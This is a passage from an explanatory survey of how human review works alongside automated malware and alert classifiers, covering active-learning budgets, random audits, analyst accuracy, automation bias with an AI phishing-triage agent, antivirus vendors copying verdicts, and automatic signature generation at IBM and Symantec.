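The programs were a random sample of about 1% of what VirusTotal received, so the full number would have been around 120,000 a day. Reviewing the same share of them would take about 8,000 reviews a day. At Doctor Web's figure of five minutes for a quick verdict, that is 667 hours of work a day, enough for 83 full-time analysts.

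A firm might not need that many reviewers. Miller and colleagues point out that it could train a classifier on part of its collection, and theirs, trained on a 1% sample, outperformed the antivirus products on VirusTotal. Analysts would then review programs from the sample, and the classifier would judge the rest. But a rare kind of malware might never appear in the sample, and then no reviewer would see it. The experiment did not test this arrangement on a full stream, so it does not show how many reviewers a large firm would need.

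Other studies also found that most of the benefit comes from the first few reviews. *CITADEL* (2025) tested a classifier for Android apps using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On one collection, it reached 90.2% with 50 reviewed apps a month and 93.5% with 400. A better selection method can also greatly reduce the number of reviews needed. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), a new method needed 50 reviewed apps a month to reach an F1 of 89%, while the best existing method needed 400.

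### When to pick the least certain files

How well uncertainty sampling works depends on how many files people can review. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on 1.5 million Windows files, sorted by month. Each rule chose a fixed share of the new files, and the researchers revealed those files' labels and retrained the classifier. The table gives the share of malware that the classifier then caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. BADGE selects uncertain files that also differ from one another.

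| Selection rule | 1% reviewed | 2% reviewed | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.0% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Least certain | 59.8% | 63.3% | 78.1% | 84.2% |
| BADGE | 69.0% | 73.5% | 79.6% | 84.8% |

The classifier caught 56.6% without retraining and 86.7% when every file was labelled. Reviewing a well-chosen tenth of the files worked almost as well as reviewing all of them. But when people reviewed only 1% or 2% of the files, random choice beat uncertainty sampling by a wide margin. Minnei and colleagues explain that a small batch of uncertain files can be unrepresentative or full of unusual files, and the classifier learns the wrong patterns from it.

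Random choice did worse on Android apps. At a budget of 1%, it left the classifier slightly worse than no retraining, while uncertainty sampling helped a little. Only a tenth of the apps were malicious, compared with about half of the Windows files. A small random batch of apps would have contained few malicious examples, which may explain the difference.

The same experiments also tested a classifier that labelled new files without human review and added its most confident verdicts to its own training data. Detection on the Windows files fell from 56.6% to between 47.4% and 52.3%, depending on the settings. When people first reviewed a small number of files, adding a modest number of automatic labels improved the results. Automatic relabelling, which Miller and colleagues also used, seems to be safe only when the classifier gets enough fresh labels from another source.

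### How selective review can miss a whole family

An overall detection rate can hide a failure to find one kind of malware. *ILAB* (Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach, 2017) gives a simple example in which a classifier arranges all files along a line, with the ones that look benign on the left. Two benign families make up 45% and 40% of the files. Two malicious families, with 4% and 10%, lie to the right of them. A third, with only 1%, lies on the left with the benign files.

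The laboratory starts with examples of the common families, so the classifier's boundary initially falls between the benign files and the 10% family. Uncertainty sampling sends analysts the files near the boundary. Their labels move the boundary to the correct place, between the benign files and the 4% family. But no analyst ever sees the 1% family, because it is far from the boundary and the classifier labels all of it benign with high confidence.

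In this example, the finished classifier catches 14 of every 15 malicious files, or 93%. It misses the last family completely, and reviewing more files chosen in the same way would not help.

Miller and colleagues' rule could have a similar weakness, since malware with low scores would never reach their reviewers. Their system would also label these files benign and train on them, which would reinforce the mistake. But if other vendors' antivirus products start to detect the malware family, the system labels it malicious whatever the classifier's score.

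Beaugnon and colleagues tested uncertainty sampling on 10,000 PDF files and about 75,000 network connections, using known labels in place of an expert. It missed many families in both collections. Their method, ILAB, uses only ten of every 100 reviews for the least certain cases. It uses the other 90 to examine families, including those that the classifier classifies as benign. Half of these 90 reviews go to typical members of each known family and half to cases that fit their family poorly, which may belong to a family that nobody has identified yet.

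ILAB found almost all the families in both collections. Looking for families made it worse than uncertainty sampling at detecting malicious connections in the early rounds, but by the end it was ahead on both collections.

A security expert then used ILAB on a day of real traffic from 463,913 internet addresses. The only malicious examples at the start were 70 obvious network scans, in which someone probes many machines for a way in. With a limit of 1,000 reviews, the expert also found slow and disguised scans, and attempts to overwhelm the network with connection requests. This shows that the method can find new kinds of attack, although nobody tried a different selection rule on the same traffic.

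Newer classifiers can have the same problem. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a language-model classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of comments. All the hateful comments in its starting examples targeted Muslims. After 1,000 further labels, the classifier found 2% of the hate speech against other religions if uncertainty sampling had picked the comments to label, 17% if they were picked at random, and 55% if the method picked the comments least like those already labelled.

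BADGE, the best method overall in Minnei and colleagues' malware experiments, led to only 10% here. It selects for variety but still gives more weight to uncertain cases, and the classifier was confidently wrong about the missing groups.

The starting examples don't always matter this much. Silcock and Löwe repeated the test with news articles, giving the classifier examples of world news but none of sport, which was also part of the target. Every method except random choice then found 86–91% of the sports articles, apparently because sport was easy to recognise after a few examples. A laboratory cannot know in advance how much its starting examples will matter, because it does not know which families are missing from them.

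### What random checks can and cannot find

Random review gives every file a chance of reaching a person, including those the classifier labels harmless with high confidence. In Beaugnon and colleagues' example, the missed family makes up about 1.2% of the files the classifier clears. An analyst who checked 260 of those files at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one member of the family.

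The number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a file from a given malware family is roughly three divided by the family's share of the cleared files. A family that makes up one in 100,000 of those files would take about 300,000 checks. Random review works well for finding fairly common blind spots but poorly for finding a single dangerous file.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, calculated how many web pages a reviewer would have to read to find one page of hate speech that a classifier had missed. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, the reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages. These would also include about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

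Checking a random sample of cleared files is useful even when it finds no malware. If an analyst examines 1,000 randomly chosen cleared files and all are harmless, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of its cleared files are malicious. That could still mean 3,000 missed files in every million cleared, but reviewing only suspicious or uncertain files would not give the laboratory any such limit.

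Random checks can sample some files more heavily than others. Attenberg and colleagues describe a standard practice of dividing cases into bands by score and taking the same number at random from each. This finds more errors than sampling all files equally, because it checks more of the cases that the classifier is unsure about. To estimate the overall error rate, the laboratory has to weight each result by the number of files it represents.

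Suppose a classifier clears 10,000 files with low scores and 200 with borderline scores, and an analyst checks 100 of each. Each low-scoring file checked represents 100 files, and each borderline one represents two. If the analyst finds one malicious file in the low band and 20 in the borderline band, the estimate is 100 + 40 = 140 missed files, or 1.4% of the total. Without weighting, the result would be 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. The calculation works only if every file had some chance of being selected and the laboratory knows that chance.

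Random choice is also harder to evade. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes how malware developers submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and change the code until no product flags it. An attacker who learned which features lead to human review could try to avoid those too. But if a laboratory picks some files purely at random, changing a file will not reduce its chance of being among them.

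Another approach is to pay people to find the classifier's mistakes. Attenberg and colleagues offered online workers up to 50 cents for each web page that their classifier got wrong, with larger rewards for mistakes it had made more confidently. More than a quarter of the pages that workers submitted were errors, both for hate speech and for adult content. When pages were instead picked at random from each score band, the error rates were 9% for hate speech and 16% for adult content. The classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that workers found. This is a good way to discover unknown weaknesses, but it cannot measure how common they are, because the workers chose where to look.

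A single review team can serve several of these purposes. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google screened online adverts for scams and malware. Google's experts decided difficult cases, labelled training examples and checked samples to measure the system's performance without bias. They could also search for harmful adverts themselves. Miller and colleagues complained that the paper omits the number of reviewers and the benefit of adding more, so it does little to help other firms decide how much of a review budget to reserve for random checks.

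## How accurately analysts judge files, and how machine verdicts sway them

A review is worth doing only if the reviewer is usually right. Miller and colleagues simulated their reviewers, so their experiment does not measure how often real analysts are right. Analysts also tend to see other detectors' verdicts before giving their own, as those in the 2015 daily-dataset study did.

### Twenty files and 110 players

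*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) measured analysts' accuracy with an online game. The players were 38 experts, most of them from security companies, and 72 students who had some training in malware analysis but no experience. Everyone judged the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine benign, within an hour.

Each round began with an empty report and 20 points. The player could buy up to 15 kinds of evidence, such as the program's network traffic or digital signature, for a point each. A correct verdict earned the remaining points and a wrong one earned nothing. Charging points for evidence let the researchers see which kinds players valued, but it may also have lowered accuracy by discouraging players from looking further.

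Experts got 16.1 of the 20 files right on average, and novices got 13.7. Guessing would give an average of ten. Nobody got all 20. Both groups bought about the same amount of evidence, but experts finished in 29 minutes and novices in 44. Among the experts, years of experience did not predict results. The five with more than ten years made two or three mistakes each, compared with the expert average of about four, but five people are too few to establish a trend.

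Experts again did worse on benign files, misjudging an average of 2.3 of the nine (26%), compared with 1.7 of the 11 malicious files (15%).

Most of the experts misjudged three files: a virus that infects other programs, a component of the video game *Fallout 4*, and a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool that the researchers had written. The tool has to intercept keystrokes, as some password-stealing malware does. Novices did better than experts on two of the three files, probably because they were guessing while the experts followed the same misleading signs. Simulating reviewers with random errors does not reproduce this kind of shared mistake.

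After the game, players said how many of their verdicts they had been unsure about. The experts were unsure about 3.6 on average, close to their average of four mistakes, but about half of them made more mistakes than they had doubts. One made seven mistakes and was unsure about three files. If a laboratory double-checked only the verdicts its analysts doubted, it would miss some of their errors.

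### What classifiers and experts notice

Aonzo and colleagues also trained two classifiers on almost 22,000 sandbox reports, leaving out the antivirus results. With all the other evidence available, the classifiers got 17 and 16 of the game's files right, about as many as an average expert, but the files they got wrong were mostly not the ones the experts got wrong. One classifier misjudged the keyboard tool, one of the three files that fooled most experts, but both classifiers got the other two right.

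Experts and classifiers also used different evidence. Experts mainly looked at what a program did when it ran, especially its network traffic, while the classifiers relied more on the contents of the file. Both classifiers gave the most weight to the file's resources, which are embedded items such as icons and menus, because malware often hides other programs there. Experts hardly ever chose to see that evidence.

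The researchers then retrained the classifiers on the kinds of evidence that experts used most, and replayed rounds from the five best experts. For each file, the classifiers received only the evidence that expert had bought. With the five most-used kinds of evidence, one classifier got four of eight files right and the other got three. With the top seven kinds, each got five of 13 right.

Aonzo and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, but the test had only 13 files, and someone tossing a coin would get five or fewer right about 29% of the time. Also, the experts had been right in every replayed round, so the classifiers could at best have equalled them.

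The result still shows that experts and classifiers work differently. Most of the experts needed no more than three kinds of evidence. The classifiers had to fill each gap in the evidence with the most common value from their training data, which made a nearly empty report resemble an ordinary one. An expert can recognise what a single clue means. For example, everyone who correctly identified one piece of adware had looked at its network traffic, which showed it contacting a malicious website.

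The players could also look up a suspicious address on the internet, while the classifiers could not gather more evidence. AI agents can now gather evidence too, so people have lost some of that advantage. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 language models on 25 security investigations, and the best model answered every question correctly in eight of them. The two strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

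People and classifiers make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This helps someone checking a machine's verdicts only if they reach a separate judgement. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first may just repeat its errors.

### Misleading antivirus labels

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough independent checking. The game included a possible test of it, because four of the 20 files came with antivirus results, and the results for two of those four were wrong. The table counts only players who looked at those results.

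| File | Products that flagged it | Experts right | Novices right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 59 of 64 (92%) |
| Benign | 0 | 27 of 29 (93%) | 57 of 63 (90%) |
| Benign | 5 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 20 of 61 (33%) |
| Malicious | 0 | 28 of 28 (100%) | 49 of 61 (80%) |

False flags seem to have misled novices badly and experts a little, while missing flags misled no experts. Aonzo and colleagues suggest that analysts believe a flag because vendors work hard to avoid false positives, but give less weight to a missing flag because they are used to new malware that no product detects yet.

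The game cannot show that the flags caused the mistakes, because the researchers did not randomly assign some players to judge the same file without the flags. The benign file with five flags was WinDirStat, which shows what is taking up disk space. It reads a huge number of files, as ransomware does, but never writes to them. Both classifiers called it malicious without seeing any antivirus results.

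Of the 18 experts who chose not to look at the results, five (28%) got WinDirStat wrong, compared with 18% of the experts who saw the false flags. This comparison is weak, since the players chose their own group and the reported counts add up to 46 experts when there were only 38, but it gives no sign that the flags made experts less accurate. There is no such comparison for novices, who were wrong about WinDirStat 67% of the time and about benign files in general 43% of the time. That difference could be due to automation bias, or WinDirStat could just be a difficult file.

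### A randomised trial with an AI agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the missing comparison group, although with emails instead of files. Bono works at Microsoft and was testing the company's own AI agent, which sorts reports of phishing (emails that try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware).

In the trial, 167 outside security analysts judged 25 emails each. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, while a control group worked without AI. The agent had judged all the real emails correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

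| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with agent | Analysts wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. A wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the threat, but a wrong "malicious" verdict made little difference. The malware game showed the reverse pattern.

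The instructions may explain part of this. Bono told the analysts that the agent was right in 95% of its "harmless" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones, so they relied more on the "harmless" verdicts, which they had more reason to trust. The order of the emails may also have contributed. The group with the agent saw the wrongly cleared email in a long run of harmless ones, while the control group saw its emails in random order.

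Relying on the agent also had benefits. Each analyst's queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent correctly cleared and one malicious email that it wrongly cleared:

- False alarms avoided: 19 × (35% − 14%) ≈ 4 per analyst.
- Extra threats missed: 1 × (46% − 17%) = 0.29 per analyst.

The analysts therefore avoided about 14 false alarms for every extra threat they missed. The trial's scoring counted one malicious email as much as four harmless ones, so by that measure they did well to trust the agent. A company that could lose its whole network to one email might weigh missed threats heavily enough to conclude the opposite.

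The trial also shows how much protection a second check loses when the reviewer sees the first verdict. Suppose the agent misses 20% of malicious emails. If analysts judged those emails as the control group did, they would miss 17% of them, and 3.4% of all malicious emails would get past both checks. If the analysts had seen the agent's verdict, 9.2% would get past both. Both rates would probably be higher with real errors, because people are more likely to misjudge an email that the agent actually got wrong than one whose verdict Bono reversed.

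Microsoft's product avoids the problem by closing the emails that the agent considers harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. But analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, which they couldn't have done if they had never seen them.

Other experiments on automation bias have had mixed results. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was weaker when experts did work in their own field, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Bono's result shows that experts can still be biased, since those analysts were professionals whose pay depended partly on accuracy.

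### When detectors copy each other

When five products flag a file, their verdicts can amount to far fewer than five separate opinions, as Kaspersky demonstrated in January 2010. An analyst who sees the five verdicts may treat them as separate.

Kaspersky created 20 harmless files and added fake malware detections for ten of them to its own product. It then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, which shares its results with antivirus vendors. Kaspersky's own account on Securelist, *On the way to better testing*, reports that ten days later up to 14 other vendors were flagging the ten files. A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same thing with one file, which more than 20 scanners eventually flagged.

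Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers used hundreds of thousands of files and could not check them all, so they often counted a file as malware if several products flagged it. A vendor that correctly left a harmless file alone could lose marks for missing it. Copying other vendors' detections improved a product's test results even when those detections were wrong.

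The rival firm ESET objected that the demonstration exaggerated the problem. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and general rules for spotting suspicious programs could explain some of the detections. Kaspersky accepted that such rules had probably caused some of them. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, staff from the two firms agreed that other scanners' results can help an analyst but should not replace checking the file.

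A case from the same year is harder to explain without copying. Panda Security had published a harmless file that its own product deliberately flagged, so that customers could test their connection to the company's servers. On 20 March 2010, Kaspersky began to detect the file as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. By the end of May, more than ten other products were calling it Bredolab, and two of them used Kaspersky's code for the variant, "djl". Separate analyses of a harmless file would be unlikely to arrive at the same wrong name.

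Doctor Web ran a similar test. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the firm had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and a week later half of all products did. Copying other vendors' verdicts also lets an attacker make rivals' products block legitimate software. In 2015 anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of doing this, which Eugene Kaspersky denied.

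Agreement among antivirus products is weaker evidence when they copy each other's verdicts. If five products each wrongly flag one harmless file in 100 and their mistakes are independent, all five will flag only one harmless file in ten billion. If four of them copy the first, all five will flag one in 100, and the four copied flags give the analyst no additional evidence.

Real products fall somewhere between these extremes. But many malware experiments, including Miller and colleagues', treat agreement among antivirus products as the correct answer. A classifier that learns the vendors' shared mistakes can therefore look more accurate than it is.

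### Alarm overload in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts decide whether each alarm is real. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

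Most of these alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The centre could not switch the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks. A more accurate detector would not solve this, because somebody would still have to know what the customer sells.

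When most alarms are false, people may stop acting on the real ones. In 2013 a new security tool at the American retailer Target detected malware that attackers had installed to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the staff distrust the tool, although one incident is not enough to prove it.

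Analysts can make correct decisions with a poor understanding of the alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six cases from the analysts' own security operations centre (SOC). The analysts correctly separated real from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted how well an analyst explained a decision. Some correct answers were probably luck, since there were only two options, so an auditor who checked only the verdicts would overestimate how well these analysts understood their alarms.

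Many analysts now ask a language model for help. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one centre sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical data or improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

An AI assistant's account of the evidence can mislead an analyst even when the analyst makes the final decision. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) compared analyses of the same malware with and without an AI assistant. On a sample called Goldoon, the assisted analysis found two behaviours that the unassisted one had not listed, but missed an encrypted value in a web address. The assistant's errors were usually noticeable because its answers were incoherent, but only an experienced analyst would notice some of them.

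For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks from language models, and a few admitted that they did not always check the output. One manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. Others blamed over-reliance on time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. The study collected opinions about over-reliance but did not measure how often it happens.

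### Which remedies researchers have measured

Sending people fewer cases seems to have the clearest benefit. The analysts in Bono's trial judged every email, but Bono calculated from their results that if they had reviewed only the emails the agent flagged, they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The shorter queue accounts for 83% of that gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations for the other 17%. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain would still be about threefold.

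*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) collects results for other tools. One tool let analysts question a detector in ordinary language, and it cut investigation time by 37% in a small evaluation. Another used several language models working together and reduced false positives by 40% on a test dataset of insider attacks.

Keeping an analyst involved also improves written summaries. In a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read.

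These results mostly concern speed and workload, and there is much less evidence on how to prevent over-reliance. Most practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This would reduce missed attacks only if analysts had time to check the extra alarms, and many are already short of time.

Another option is to have people record their own verdict before they see the machine's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. Judging first may therefore protect people from a machine's errors, but they also lose some of its help.

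Many practitioners also wanted explanations for models' verdicts, although one warned that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. Bono's false verdicts came with plausible explanations, and nearly half the analysts accepted the false verdicts of "harmless". But no group in the trial saw the verdicts without the explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations made the analysts more or less careful.

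## Building automatic signatures that spare legitimate software

If an analyst wrongly calls a file malicious, the mistake mostly affects the people who have that file. A bad signature does more damage because antivirus software checks it against the files on every customer's computer. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues report in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* (2009) that Symantec needed to send signatures to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day. If one of those signatures matched a popular legitimate program, the software would flag that program for every customer who had it.

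Kephart argued in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994) that a false positive can do more harm than the virus itself. Users may erase a program they need, lose hours or days of work, and then stop using antivirus software altogether. Companies whose programs were wrongly flagged were furious, which had led to at least one lawsuit against a major antivirus vendor.

### Choosing a signature by hand

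Experts originally chose signatures by hand. *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, an IBM patent by Kephart first filed in 1993, describes the process. An expert translated the virus's machine code into readable instructions, discarded the parts likely to change between copies, and picked a remaining passage that seemed unlikely to occur in normal programs. The bytes of that passage, usually 16 to 32 of them, became the signature.

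For the last step, the expert had to guess about programs they had never seen. Even the best experts sometimes guessed wrong, and the analysis could take hours or days. Griffin and colleagues add that hand-made signatures often used text that the malware's author could easily change, such as the author's name or a pop-up message.

### IBM's estimate of a false match

Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold of IBM replaced guesswork with a calculation of how likely each candidate signature was to appear in legitimate software. They collected half a gigabyte of ordinary programs to represent such software. Most 16-byte sequences from a virus would not appear in this collection at all, so searching it for each candidate would not have been enough to rank them.

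Their method instead counted shorter sequences, of up to five or eight bytes, which occur often enough to count. It used these counts to estimate how likely each full candidate was to occur in legitimate software, and chose the candidate with the lowest estimate. The estimated probabilities were inaccurate because the bytes in real programs depend on each other over distances longer than eight bytes. But they ranked the candidates roughly correctly, which was enough to pick a good one.

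IBM also needed a threshold for rejecting a signature. The patent's method randomly divides the collection of programs into three sets. It takes thousands of byte sequences from the first set and treats them as if they were signatures. It then estimates their probabilities from the second set and checks which ones occur in the third. The threshold should keep false positives well below 1% while accepting perhaps 5–25% of the safe sequences. Rejecting most safe sequences does little harm, since a virus contains many candidates and the scanner needs only one.

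With this system, IBM kept up with new viruses using one expert who worked on them half-time. Some other vendors employed a dozen or more analysts.

### Why the method failed on home computers

After Symantec acquired IBM's technology, it found that the method produced many false positives, which its engineers attributed to differences between the two companies' customers. IBM's antivirus product ran mainly in companies, so IBM could collect a fairly representative set of the programs its customers used. Symantec also had to protect home users, who used a much wider range of software.

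Griffin and colleagues report no experiment testing this explanation, but it fits how IBM set its threshold. All three sets came from the same collection, so the check could show only how well the estimates worked on more software of the same kind.

Making such a collection bigger does not solve the problem. If a signature matches none of a million office programs, the vendor can be fairly confident that it will match very few other office programs, but still has no evidence about video games. A measured false-positive rate therefore applies only to the kinds of harmless cases that were tested, and a detector can pass a very large test in one setting and then flag many harmless cases in another.

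### How Hancock chose signatures

In 2008, Symantec saw more than a million distinct malware samples, more than in all previous years combined, and most of its signatures matched only one file each. Griffin and colleagues built a system there called Hancock, which looked for 48-byte sequences that occurred in many variants of the same malware. Since no collection of legitimate software could represent everything on home computers, Hancock put each candidate signature through several different checks.

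The first check used a model of legitimate software, which estimated the probability of each byte from the four bytes before it. For a byte *e* that follows the bytes *abcd*, the formula was:

p(*e* | *abcd*) = [count(*abcde*) / count(*abcd*)] × (1 − ε) + p(*e* | *bcd*) × ε

ε = √32 / (√32 + √count(*abcd*))

The first part is the share of *abcd*'s appearances in the legitimate programs that were followed by *e*. If *abcd* is rare, this share is unreliable, so the model also uses the probability of *e* after the shorter context *bcd*. The escape weight, ε, determines how much the shorter context counts. It is 0.8 if *abcd* appeared twice, 0.5 if it appeared 32 times and 0.2 if it appeared 512 times.

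Suppose *abcd* occurred 32 times and *e* came next in eight of them, a share of 0.25. If the probability of *e* after *bcd* is 0.05, the estimate is:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15

If *e* had never followed *abcd*, the estimate would be 0.025. Without the escape term, it would be zero. The model multiplies the probabilities of all 48 bytes to get the probability of the whole signature, so that would be zero too. A signature whose bytes each had a probability of 0.15 would have a probability of about 2⁻¹³¹, which is below the limit of 2⁻⁹⁰ that Hancock used in its main tests, so it would pass.

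In a test on 24-byte sequences from malware, a suitable threshold on the model's estimates rejected 99% of the sequences that also occurred in legitimate software and accepted almost half of the others. But a few of the sequences found in legitimate software had extremely low estimates, so the model was not sufficient by itself.

The second check removed library code, ready-made code for common tasks such as opening files, because malware authors use the same libraries as everyone else. An existing tool could recognise about 120 libraries, but it matched strictly and missed slightly altered versions. Hancock therefore also excluded any function that a known library function called, and any function in a short gap between two library functions. This sometimes removed code that was unique to the malware, but the only loss was a possible signature.

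Another check encoded the preferences of Symantec's analysts. It gave points for features such as unusual constants and strange sequences of arithmetic, which malware often uses to disguise its code.

Hancock then compared the malware files that contained the candidate. If many unrelated malware families share a sequence, it probably comes from a library they all use, and legitimate programs may use that library too. Hancock therefore favored signatures whose matching files resembled one another and contained the sequence in about the same place.

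One rejected signature shows why this check was needed. Its probability under the model was 2⁻¹⁰⁷, well below the limit, and it barely met the analysts' criteria. But the seven files it matched fell into six groups, and its instructions looked like ordinary program code. The best signature from the same set of malware matched 73 files, all in one group.

Finally, Hancock searched a store of legitimate files for the candidate itself. To speed up the search, the researchers built an index, like that of a book, listing where short pieces of code occurred, so the computer compared the full sequence only in those places. With 32 gigabytes of legitimate files, it could check 100 sequences a second. Symantec's existing test for hand-made signatures took several hours because it ran the whole antivirus scanner over the files. A product team therefore planned to use the index to give signature writers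 immediate feedback.

### What the tests found

The larger test used 46,288 malware files from 2007 and 2008. The researchers trained the model on 31 gigabytes of legitimate software, used another 1.8 gigabytes to filter candidate signatures, and tested the finished ones on 213 gigabytes.

| Settings | Malware matched | Signatures | Signatures that matched legitimate files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 14.1% | 1,650 | 7 (0.42%) |
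| Normal | 11.7% | 767 | 2 (0.26%) |
| Normal, with a tighter limit on position | 11.3% | 715 | 0 |
| Strict | 4.4% | 206 | 0 |

Griffin and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Hancock. If this means the share of signatures that wrongly flag legitimate software, the test was too small to establish it. Even if the test found no bad signatures among 715, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. That estimate applies only to legitimate software similar to the test collection.

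The researchers also relaxed the strict settings one at a time. Dropping the limit on position let through ten bad signatures and increased the amount of malware matched by 21%. Dropping the limit on the number of groups let through 16 bad signatures and increased the malware matched by 62%. But requiring the matching files to share only one further sequence, instead of two, increased the malware matched by 89% and let through no bad signatures.

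The project's biggest surprise was the small share of malware that its signatures matched. Griffin and colleagues suspected that malware authors had begun producing many families with few variants each, which leaves fewer shared sequences to find. Hancock also excluded 59% of the original malware files because they were packed and it could not unpack them.

Signatures made of several separate pieces matched about twice as much malware without a false positive as signatures made of one piece, because a legitimate file would have to contain every piece to match. However, the researchers tested them on only 35 gigabytes of legitimate software.

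### What Hancock left to people

A signature taken from a packed file would probably match the packer's own unpacking code, and would then flag every program packed with that tool. Legitimate developers use packers too, so Hancock put the byte sequences from packed files on a list of forbidden signatures. Griffin and colleagues wanted a person to decide explicitly whether to block each packer.

Whether to block all software that uses a particular packer depends on who uses the packer and how much disruption the vendor will accept in return for blocking more malware. Hancock could measure how often a sequence occurred in its collections, but the vendor could not determine from those counts how much disruption was acceptable.

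People also judged whether the finished signatures looked safe. Symantec's analysts wanted more from a signature than zero matches in the store. In a smaller test on 2,363 files from August 2008, the researchers rated 30 signatures with no false positives and judged 10 good, 11 poor and 9 bad. The strict settings left six signatures, all rated good, but cut the share of malware matched from 22.6% to 11.7%.

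Nobody showed that the nine "bad" signatures would have flagged legitimate programs on customers' computers. The ratings were opinions about how generic the code looked. But checking signatures against Symantec's collection could only reveal matches with software already in it, and a person who recognised ordinary-looking code had some chance of spotting a problem outside it.

Engineers also remained responsible for the malware that Hancock could not handle. Their handmade signatures had suffered because they had too little time, and the researchers hoped that automating the easier cases would let the engineers do better work on the hard ones.

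### Independent false-alarm tests

A vendor that tests its own signatures also chooses which legitimate files to test them against. Independent laboratories run tests with their own collections of files and publish the results, which gives vendors a commercial reason to avoid false positives on software they might have overlooked.

The *Malware Protection Test* (2026) by AV-Comparatives, an antivirus testing organisation, ran 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples and a set of clean files in March 2026. The products raised between two and 54 false alarms each, with an average of 14. AV-Comparatives allows ten false alarms before it lowers a product's award, which ranges from Advanced+ down to Tested.

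| Product | Malware blocked | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 99.98% | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 99.97% | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 99.93% | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 99.59% | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 99.17% | 54 | Tested |

F-Secure tied for the most malware blocked but received a lower award than Microsoft, which missed five more samples but raised 16 fewer false alarms. False alarms lowered the awards of eight products in all. The magazine tests that Kaspersky criticised in 2010 had encouraged vendors to copy each other's detections. Penalising false alarms makes copying riskier, because a vendor that copies a mistake can lose marks for it.

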